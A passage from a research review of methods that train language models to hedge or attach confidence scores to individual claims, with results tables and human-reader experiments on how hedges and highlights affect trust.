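Here *y*₊ is the better answer and *y*₋ the worse one, π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned after the first stage, and *β* limits how far π moves from π₀. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Because the worst answers contain doubts about true claims, this stage explicitly discourages blanket hedging, unlike the span-level methods above.

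To keep the text readable, the researchers limit doubts to 20% of the claims in a good version. If an answer has 20 true claims and 15 false ones, their formula turns 5 of the false ones into doubts and removes the other 10, so the training teaches omission as well as hedging.

They report two measures. *Factual accuracy* is the share of unhedged claims that are true. *Uncertain accuracy* is the share of hedges that are justified. To test a hedge, they turn it into a short question, such as "Where did Marwick teach?" They count the hedge as justified if it concerns a specific detail and the model answers the question wrongly. Uncertain accuracy is therefore a form of hedge precision, and the paper has no equivalent measure of hedge recall.

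The table gives factual accuracy, then uncertain accuracy, for Mistral-7B. WildHallucinations is a set of questions about things that people have asked chatbots about.

| Training | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% / no hedges | 86.2% / no hedges | 71.5% / no hedges |
| None, but asked to express uncertainty | 43.6% / 76.6% | 88.5% / 29.9% | 75.4% / 48.6% |
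| First stage | 54.5% / 77.1% | 88.6% / 43.5% | 79.2% / 51.1% |
| Both stages | 65.4% / 80.7% | 91.3% / 54.6% | 84.4% / 61.8% |

Only 14% of the original LongFact claims were false, so a precision of 55% suggests that the hedges were far from random. Still, nearly half of the hedges concerned something the model could answer or were too vague to count. The 81% precision on biographies is less impressive, because 61% of the original claims were false and simply asking the model to express uncertainty already achieved 77%.

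Training also made the hedges more specific. Yang and colleagues sorted the hedges in biographies by topic. Models that were only prompted often wrote sentences like "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life," which give the reader nothing to check. The trained models more often wrote sentences like "I am not sure when Annabel was born." This follows from the training data, where every hedge started from a single claim.

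Doubts about dates made up 26% of the hedges for Mistral and 39% for Llama 3, so the models may simply have learned to doubt dates. The unjustified hedges were spread fairly evenly over topics, which is some evidence against this. Another experiment suggests that the models learned something about the gaps in their own knowledge. The second stage changed Llama 3's uncertain accuracy by +1, +3 and +8 percentage points on the three question sets when the model trained on its own answers, and by −2, +1 and +2 points when it trained on Mistral's.

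### A score after every sentence

A number can express finer degrees of doubt than a phrase like "I'm not sure." In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The training does little to discourage the models from writing a false sentence if they give it a low score.

The models first learned the format from examples. One version then went through reinforcement learning on WildHallucinations, with a frozen copy of the model checking each sentence against search results. If *c* is the score divided by 10 and *f* is the sentence's factuality between 0 and 1, the main reward is the average over sentences of

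*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*), rescaled.

The reward is the log score described earlier. With the constants in the published code, giving a sentence a confidence of 10 has a higher expected reward than giving it a 9 only if the model is more than about 98% sure that the sentence is true. Another version used DPO on pairs of answers with the same sentences, one with confidence scores that matched GPT-4o's factuality ratings and one with random wrong scores.

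The researchers tested the models in two ways. In *free-form tagging*, the model writes its own answer and scores it. In *iterative tagging*, it scores a fixed text sentence by sentence, so a model can't do better by writing easier sentences. The table shows the calibration error for Llama 3 on the second test, then the rank correlation between confidence and factuality. LUQ samples several answers and measures how well they agree with each sentence.

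| Method | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060 / 0.09 | 0.241 / 0.01 | 0.237 / 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.215 / 0.57 | 0.295 / 0.64 | 0.232 / 0.63 |
| Imitation only | 0.152 / 0.51 | 0.258 / 0.56 | 0.259 / 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.025 / 0.57 | 0.042 / 0.65 | 0.062 / 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.050 / 0.60 | 0.073 / 0.66 | 0.017 / 0.63 |

Training greatly reduced the calibration error compared with LUQ but hardly improved the ranking of sentences. LUQ's scores measure agreement between samples, not probability, so rescaling them might close much of the calibration gap. LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed. In free-form tagging, it was about 20 times as fast as LUQ because it needs no extra samples.

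Sampling can reveal information that the scores don't contain. When the researchers averaged LUQ with the DPO model's free-form scores, the correlation on biographies rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.06 to 0.18. On short trivia questions, the two trained versions had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.71, compared with 0.73 for checking answers against other samples and 0.86 for a method trained on that question set.

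In one printed example, the model was asked about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence. It wrote that the ruling gave the job of evaluating experts to a court-appointed panel, and gave this false sentence a confidence score of 8. Three sentences later, it correctly described the judge as the "gatekeeper" for such evidence and scored that 10. It gave a lower score, 5, to the false claim that all states had to adopt the standard.

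A score for a sentence with several claims is also ambiguous, like the percentages that Band and colleagues' model gave to lists of teams.

### Calibration first, then factuality

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method that attaches a confidence to each claim before the model writes its final answer. The model reasons about the question, then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system drops claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. The model then writes an answer from the rest, with the confidence next to each claim.

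Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from its own outputs, after a larger model has corrected the confidences to fit search-based verdicts. Reinforcement learning then encourages claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. DPO trains calibration. The two outputs in each pair contain the same claims, but the better one has corrected confidences and corrected reasoning about them.
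3. Reinforcement learning trains factuality. A true claim earns 1 − *ε* and a false one loses *ε*, with *ε* set to 0.6. The training signal covers only the words of the claims and leaves out the confidences, to protect what the model learned in the second stage.

The payoff in the last stage sets a threshold like the one described earlier. A claim with probability *p* earns *p* − 0.6 on average, so the model should list it only if *p* is above 0.6. With *ε* = 1, true claims would earn nothing, so the model would do best to list no claims. Liu and Wang tried values this high and found that the model became too conservative and its recall fell.

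The table gives accuracy and AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B after each stage. FactBench is a set of questions from real conversations with language models.

| After stage | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Format and relevance | 78.1% / 0.605 | 83.7% / 0.598 | 49.2% / 0.618 |
| 2. Calibration | 82.5% / 0.648 | 89.8% / 0.656 | 64.7% / 0.688 |
| 3. Factuality | 84.4% / 0.667 | 90.2% / 0.669 | 65.9% / 0.676 |

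For comparison, a model trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward for precision, detail and relevance had accuracies of 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1%. CURE also improved Qwen3-4B, raising its accuracy on FactBench from 53.2% to 80.4% and its AUROC from 0.512 to 0.661.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the second stage, even though its training pairs differed only in confidence and the reasoning behind it. Liu and Wang conclude that learning to recognise uncertainty also helps a model state facts correctly. The model may instead have started to list fewer or safer claims. Claim counts for each stage would help distinguish these explanations.

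On biographies, CURE's confidences were no better than the original model's word probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.691 and a calibration error of 0.124, compared with 0.676 and 0.189 for CURE. Liu and Wang attribute this mainly to the original model being less accurate and giving uniformly low confidence. That could explain its low calibration error but not its AUROC, since uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5.

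### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

CURE shows readers the confidence of every claim that passes the threshold. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's confidence out of the answer. Its method, Calibration-Aware Generation, lets the model explore ideas freely in its reasoning but teaches it to commit only to the reliable ones.

The training data started with a model's reasoning on 5,000 questions. VeriScore checked each step by splitting it into claims and searching the web for evidence. A step was "reliable" if enough of its claims had support and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then edited the final answers, removing or softening anything that came from unreliable steps. In a check of 1,000 edited answers, the average factuality score rose from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the answers contained only information from the original reasoning or answer.

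The models learned by imitation to write the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer. Smaller models then went through a second stage of training, in which a larger trained model guided them word by word on their own outputs.

The main results combine the share of supported claims with a measure of helpfulness. The table gives averages over five sets of questions. The middle rows come from an ablation in which the researchers removed one half of the method.

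| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 67.5 |
| Reliability labels, original answers | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Edited answers, no labels | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| Labels and edited answers | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| Abstention training | 24.2 | 44.2 |

Editing the answers helped more than adding the labels, but the two worked best together. Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its labels by flipping some of them before it wrote the answer. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter, so the labels influence how much the model says. The researchers also report that the labels matched the truth of the reasoning steps better than the original model's own judgements did.

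### Matching the model's own consistency

All the methods so far train confidence against the truth. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly aim for faithfulness as Yona and colleagues define it, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. The model writes a confidence for each sentence, and the reward compares it with how much several sampled answers agree. Smaller parts of the method also reward correctness, calibration against the truth, and the right format.

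What distinguishes the method, RLMF, is a second judgement. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful. Training then calculates

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

and multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + *Z* if the answer was more faithful than average. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. A prediction of 0.9 when the actual share is 0.5 still gives 1.84. The multiplier therefore mostly gives extra weight to faithful answers, and the quality of the prediction makes a smaller difference.

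A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, can then turn the numerical confidence levels into hedges that suit the subject and audience. This separates estimating confidence from deciding how to express it.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten sets of questions. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 31% |
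| + ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| + RLMF | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% |
| + ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| + RLMF | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, prompted for faithfulness | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted for faithfulness | 0.70 | 78% |

After the rewriting step, faithfulness was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, so little was lost between numbers and words.

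On Llama, RLMF was more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning but had a worse Brier score (0.26 against 0.20). The choice of training questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues selected questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness very high or very low. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen still became much more faithful in reporting its uncertainty, reaching 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

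### Whether confidence kept its range

A model with uniform confidence can again have a low calibration error. The untrained Llama 3 in the LoVeC experiment had a calibration error of 0.06 on WildHallucinations, but the correlation between its confidence scores and the truth was only 0.09. It probably gave most sentences a similar high score.

Liu and Wang produced a similar collapse when they trained calibration and factuality together. They gave each claim a reward of

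*z* + 1 − (*z* − *c*)² − *ε*,

where *z* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and *c* is the stated confidence. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. The table compares this with other ways of continuing after the first stage, all on FactBench.

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.620 |
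| Joint, with true and false claims rebalanced | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| Calibration only, by reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| Calibration only, by DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then factuality | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

They offer two explanations for the collapse. One is that high confidence is rewarded more often as claims become more accurate. The other is that reinforcement learning compares answers containing different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflect which claims are true rather than whether the confidence levels fit them. DPO avoids this second problem because both answers in each pair contain the same claims.

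The fourth row suggests that separating the two goals was not enough. Calibration by reinforcement learning alone left the AUROC roughly unchanged, and it improved only with DPO. If *ε* was still 0.6, the joint reward also gave an honestly rated claim 0.4 + *p*² on average, which is positive even when the claim is certainly false. This is the padding problem described earlier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

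LoVeC shows that reinforcement learning can teach varied and informative confidence. It may have succeeded because its reward depended almost entirely on confidence. A fully true sentence added at most 1.5 points to a confidence reward that could reach about 32. The log score also mattered, since replacing it with a quadratic reward raised the calibration error on WildHallucinations from 0.025 to 0.087, and replacing it with a linear one raised the error to 0.108. The correlation fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.55 and 0.54, respectively.

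As with Band and colleagues' biographies, much of the variation could be between subjects rather than within each answer. One LoVeC result adds to this concern. When the researchers hid the model's scores for earlier sentences, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They suggest that earlier scores serve as a local reference point, but the model may also be partly repeating its overall confidence about the subject. The main results of all five papers pool claims or sentences from many answers, so they don't show how much of the variation is within answers.

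### Hedges, tags and omissions

The five methods would produce quite different versions of Edda Marwick's biography. The table uses the same beliefs as before (0.8 for the mosses, 0.6 for Leeds and 0.3 for 1952), and its wording is invented.

| Method | Studied mosses | Taught at Leeds | Died in 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGU | She studied mosses. | I'm not sure where she taught. | I don't know when she died. |
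| LoVeC | She studied mosses (8/10). | She taught at Leeds (6/10). | She died in 1952 (3/10). |
| CURE, threshold 0.5 | She studied mosses (0.8). | She taught at Leeds (0.6). | left out |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | She studied mosses. | left out or softened | left out |
| RLMF with rewriting | She probably studied mosses. | She may have taught at Leeds. | I doubt it, but she might have died in 1952. |

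Numerical tags leave the most options for presenting a claim. A program can hide claims with low scores, as CURE does, or turn the scores into words, as RLMF does. Readers cannot recover a claim that an answer omits. LoGU's hedges fall in between, because they identify the missing detail but often leave out the model's guess. For example, the LoGU version does not say that Marwick died around 1952, which is close to the truth.

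The number of true claims also depends on the kind of output. Yang and colleagues counted the claims in Mistral's answers before and after both stages of LoGU.

| Questions | True claims | False claims | Hedged claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallucinations | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

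The paper concludes that training preserves the total amount of information, but its total includes statements such as "I am not sure when she was born." On LongFact, the model lost 6.6 true claims and 2.5 false ones, or about 2.6 true claims for every false one. Removing claims at random would have lost about 6 true claims for every false one, so the model was selective, but this was still a large loss. In biographies, about 27 plain claims disappeared and only 6 hedges replaced them. Most of the change was therefore omission, as the 20% limit on doubts in the training data would suggest.

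LoVeC's training hardly changed the length or factuality of the model's answers. On WildHallucinations, they averaged 134 words before training and 131 to 134 afterwards, and factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.73 or 0.74. Averaging the score over sentences could have encouraged the model to write only one safe sentence, but additional rewards for informativeness and a penalty for drifting from the original model probably prevented that.

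Calibration-Aware Generation shortened the answers of the three Qwen models by 56% to 63%. Luo and colleagues report that overall informativeness did not suffer, but their helpfulness measure stops rising once an answer has a set number of supported claims. If that number is 20, an answer with 28 true claims and 12 false ones gets a combined score of 0.82. Dropping 10 of each raises the score to 0.90, even though it removes more than a third of the true claims.

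CURE's recall was competitive with that of the original model on FactRBench, a benchmark that lists the facts a good answer should contain. Liu and Wang also plotted accuracy against recall for different thresholds, and CURE had the better trade-off at all reasonable settings. Raising the threshold can still remove many true claims. On FactBench, about 84 of every 100 claims were true and the AUROC was 0.667. If the confidences of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that removes 8 of the 16 false claims would also remove about 23 true ones, and accuracy would rise only from 84% to 89%. If the system attached a warning to the same claims instead, the reader would keep all 84 true claims, but 23 would have an unnecessary warning.

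## Experiments with people who read hedged answers

A hedge is useful only if it changes what readers do with a claim. The scores used so far don't measure this. Band and colleagues' human readers saw the true answer, so they never had to decide what to believe. Other researchers have given people hedged or highlighted answers and recorded how often they reached the right conclusion, how often they accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, and how long they spent checking.

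An experiment needs to measure how often readers accept right answers as well as wrong ones, because a reader who rejects everything never accepts an error. Well-placed hedges should make readers reject wrong answers and keep accepting right ones, while blanket hedges might make them reject more of both.

### Time to check 20 claims

Models A and B from the section on measurement each wrote 100 claims, 20 of them false. Model A hedged every claim equally, and Model B hedged 20 claims, of which 16 were false. Suppose a reader has time to check 20 claims.

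| | Errors found | Errors left in the 80 unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model B: the reader checks the 20 hedged claims | 16 | 4 (5%) |
| Model A: the reader checks 20 claims at random | 4 on average | 16 (20%) |

To find 16 errors in Model A's text, the reader would have to check 80 claims on average.

This comparison assumes that every check takes the same time and reveals the truth, and that all errors matter equally. It also assumes that readers follow the hedges, can't tell from a claim's content whether it is suspicious, and spend the same time checking both texts. Real readers may not behave this way.

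### Random hedges when readers can look things up

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."), so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source.

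| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Minutes per question | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the answers and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects, which were not significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because participants accepted fewer wrong answers.

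Random hedges made people more accurate by encouraging them to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Searching could show them whether an answer was right, which a random hedge could not. Their accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (76%) as on unhedged ones (74%), so the hedges may have made them warier of the AI in general.

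Being wary of the AI helped readers because it was wrong half the time. People without the AI did better than people who saw its unhedged answers. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, readers would have become less accurate by relying instead on a search that is right 74% of the time. First-person hedges also made people want to use the system less.

In the checking example, blanket hedges could also help by making the reader check more. If Model A's hedges led the reader to check 40 claims instead of 20, the reader would find 8 errors on average instead of 4. That is still half as many as Model B's reader finds with 20 checks.

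### Hedges placed by an oracle and by the model

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) directly compared well-placed hedges with poorly placed ones. The study used recordings of a puzzle task in which a human helper tells an AI worker which of 24 pieces to place. Only the helper can see the target pattern, and only the worker can see the pieces. An instruction such as "the pink spiral" may fit several pieces, and the worker chose the right piece only 36% of the time in these recordings.

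The researchers recruited 210 people in the UK and assigned 41 to 43 of them to each of five versions of the worker's messages. Participants took the helper's perspective and chose whether to accept each placement, have it undone, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. In one version, an "oracle" with access to the right piece added hedges to about half of the wrong placements and to none of the right ones. In another, the hedges depended on the worker's own uncertainty, which the researchers measured by asking the model for a probability for each piece. They added a hedge when those probabilities were spread widely enough.

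| Worker's message | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original, often vague | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description and oracle hedges | 36% | 74% |
| Description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original, but with the board visible | 30% | 65% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the target. Oracle hedges reduced acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 percentage points (*p* = 0.049) and had little effect on acceptance of right ones. LACIE's human listeners showed a similar pattern when they read a trained model's answers.

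Hedges based on the model's uncertainty were much less useful. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of right placements by 18 points and of wrong ones by only 7. Neither change was significant, but participants were significantly worse at telling right placements from wrong ones than with oracle hedges.

The next table separates placements with a hedge from those without one. Each cell gives acceptance with the description alone, then with hedges added.

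| Placement | Oracle hedges | Hedges from the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right, hedged | none | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The fall from 59% to 34% was significant, but the fall from 57% to 41% was not. The largest change, from 87% to 49%, comes from only 13 placements, and the researchers report it without testing it. This change suggests that a misplaced hedge can make people reject something they would otherwise have recognised as right.

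The model's hedges had a precision of 69%, only slightly above the error rate of 64%. On these recordings, the model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5, so the experiment compares perfect precision with nearly random hedging. It doesn't show how people would respond to a signal of intermediate quality, such as one from the probes of Obeso and colleagues.

Poelitz and colleagues cite the medical experiment as a case where hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. That fits the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers within each group, but people who saw first-person hedges were more accurate than people who saw none. The results of the two experiments may differ because Kim and colleagues let people consult other sources, so a random hedge could prompt a useful search. The puzzle participants had only the recorded conversation and had to guess.

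The puzzle is also quite different from reading a biography. Each message makes one main claim, and readers can compare it with the target pattern. A reader of Edda Marwick's biography has no such pattern and may find a dozen hedges in one paragraph. Participants' choices also had no consequences, because the recorded conversation did not change.

### Marking errors inside a long answer

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, varied which claims were marked within a long answer, though they used coloured highlights instead of verbal hedges. They showed ChatGPT biographies of little-known people to 148 employees of their company. The biographies contained 34 claims on average, and human annotators had labelled 43% of the claims as false. Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions. After each one, they judged whether a statement from the original biography was correct,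 and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia page | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.2 |
| False claims highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.2 |
| True claims highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.3 |
| False claims removed | 86% | 59% | 3.9 |
| False claims made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.9 |

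The highlights followed the human labels exactly, so a reader who treated every highlighted claim as false and every other claim as true would have made almost no mistakes. Yet readers of the highlighted version were right only 66% of the time. They did significantly worse than readers of the versions with claims removed or made vague, but not significantly worse than readers of the unmarked version. With 27 to 33 people per version, the sample was too small to establish whether the highlights did harm.

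The readers who saw false claims highlighted also opened Wikipedia least often. That difference was not significant either, but a warning should make readers check more often. Some of them may have misunderstood the colour or taken the highlights as a substitute for checking. As a group, they accepted false statements significantly more often than readers of the vague version, even though the highlights marked those statements as doubtful.

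These results favour omission and vagueness over flags, but the test suited both because only false claims were removed. Readers lost no true claims and had no false ones left to mislead them. A system that relied on a model's own uncertainty would also delete true claims, as most of the training methods in the previous sections did. The questions also didn't measure the value of a doubtful but nearly correct claim, such as 1952 for Marwick's death.

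Highlighting also performed poorly in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first on their own and then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The advice came unmarked, with its uncertain tokens highlighted, with a general disclaimer, or without a direct answer.

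The warnings and other changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Highlighting had the least effect. Uncertain tokens are a poor guide to errors in reasoning, because a model may be unsure how to phrase a correct step. The disclaimer was the only version that made people better at choosing when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. The disclaimer is a blanket warning, so this is another case where one helped. As with the medical questions, people had another way to judge the answer, since they had already worked through the problem themselves.

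### What readers take a phrase to mean

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when different phrases introduced them.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
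| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

People treated "I'm not sure, maybe it's" almost as a refusal to answer. If a model uses the phrase for claims that are true 40% of the time, readers will ignore nearly all of them, including the true ones. Reliance differed by 32 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", though the two sound almost interchangeable. The listed percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so smaller differences may be noise.

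These figures measure whether people relied on an answer, not how likely they thought it was to be right. Someone who thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being right may sensibly decline to rely on it. Readers may therefore treat a verbal hedge mainly as an instruction about whether to use the claim, even if the model uses it to express a probability.

Numbers are more precise, but people also interpret them differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

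The researchers then showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and most versions included an indication of high or low confidence that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference was significant but very small, given that the percentage labels were 85% and 30%. Each label covered a whole answer, and participants only gave ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about hedges on individual claims or about decisions.

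*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. It compared three models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. With the default wording, people's confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, though people generally remained less well calibrated than the models.

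The researchers applied this selection to ratings they had already collected, so they estimated the benefit of matched wording without testing it on new readers.

### Trust in claims without a flag

Selective hedges carry a risk that blanket hedges avoid. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting uncertain spans, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the rest of the text. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a high-confidence label to mean that the AI had already verified the answer and that she didn't need to. Highlighting methods based on a model's consistency would also leave its most confident errors in the unhighlighted text, which looks safest.

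The experiments offer only weak evidence on how often this happens. In the puzzle study, acceptance of unhedged wrong placements rose from 56% to 62% with the model's own hedges, but the increase was not significant. With oracle hedges it fell from 51% to 37%, so people seem to have become warier of unhedged messages too. In the medical experiment, agreement with unhedged answers was 80% in the first-person group and 85% in the impersonal group, compared with 81% among people who saw no hedges. The researchers did not test these differences.

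The checking example shows when over-trust would matter. Suppose an alert reader notices 30% of the errors in the unchecked claims, perhaps because a date looks odd, while a reader who trusts unflagged claims checks only the flagged ones and notices no errors in the rest. The table adds a model with weak flags, which marks eight claims. Five of those are false, so its flags cover a quarter of the errors, about the same share as the hedges of the released models that Sadi and colleagues tested.

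| Hedges | Errors found by a trusting reader | Errors found by an alert reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model B: 20 flags, 16 on errors | 16 | 17.2 |
| Weak flags: 8 flags, 5 on errors | 5 | 10.9 |
| Model A: every claim hedged | no unflagged claims | 8.8 |

The alert reader of the weakly flagged text uses the 12 remaining checks on random unflagged claims. A reader who over-trusts Model B's flags misses about one error that an alert reader would catch. With the weak flags, the over-trusting reader misses about six, and catches fewer errors than an alert reader of a text that hedges everything. Selective hedging therefore needs good recall as well as good precision, unless readers keep checking claims after the last flag.

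Designers can try to discourage over-trust by showing how confident a model is in each highlight. *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts an answer relies on, had a separate model rate its confidence in each highlight. The model gave low ratings to 14% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6% of those in right ones. But it rated 73% of the highlights in wrong answers as high confidence, so a display based on these ratings would reassure readers about most of them.
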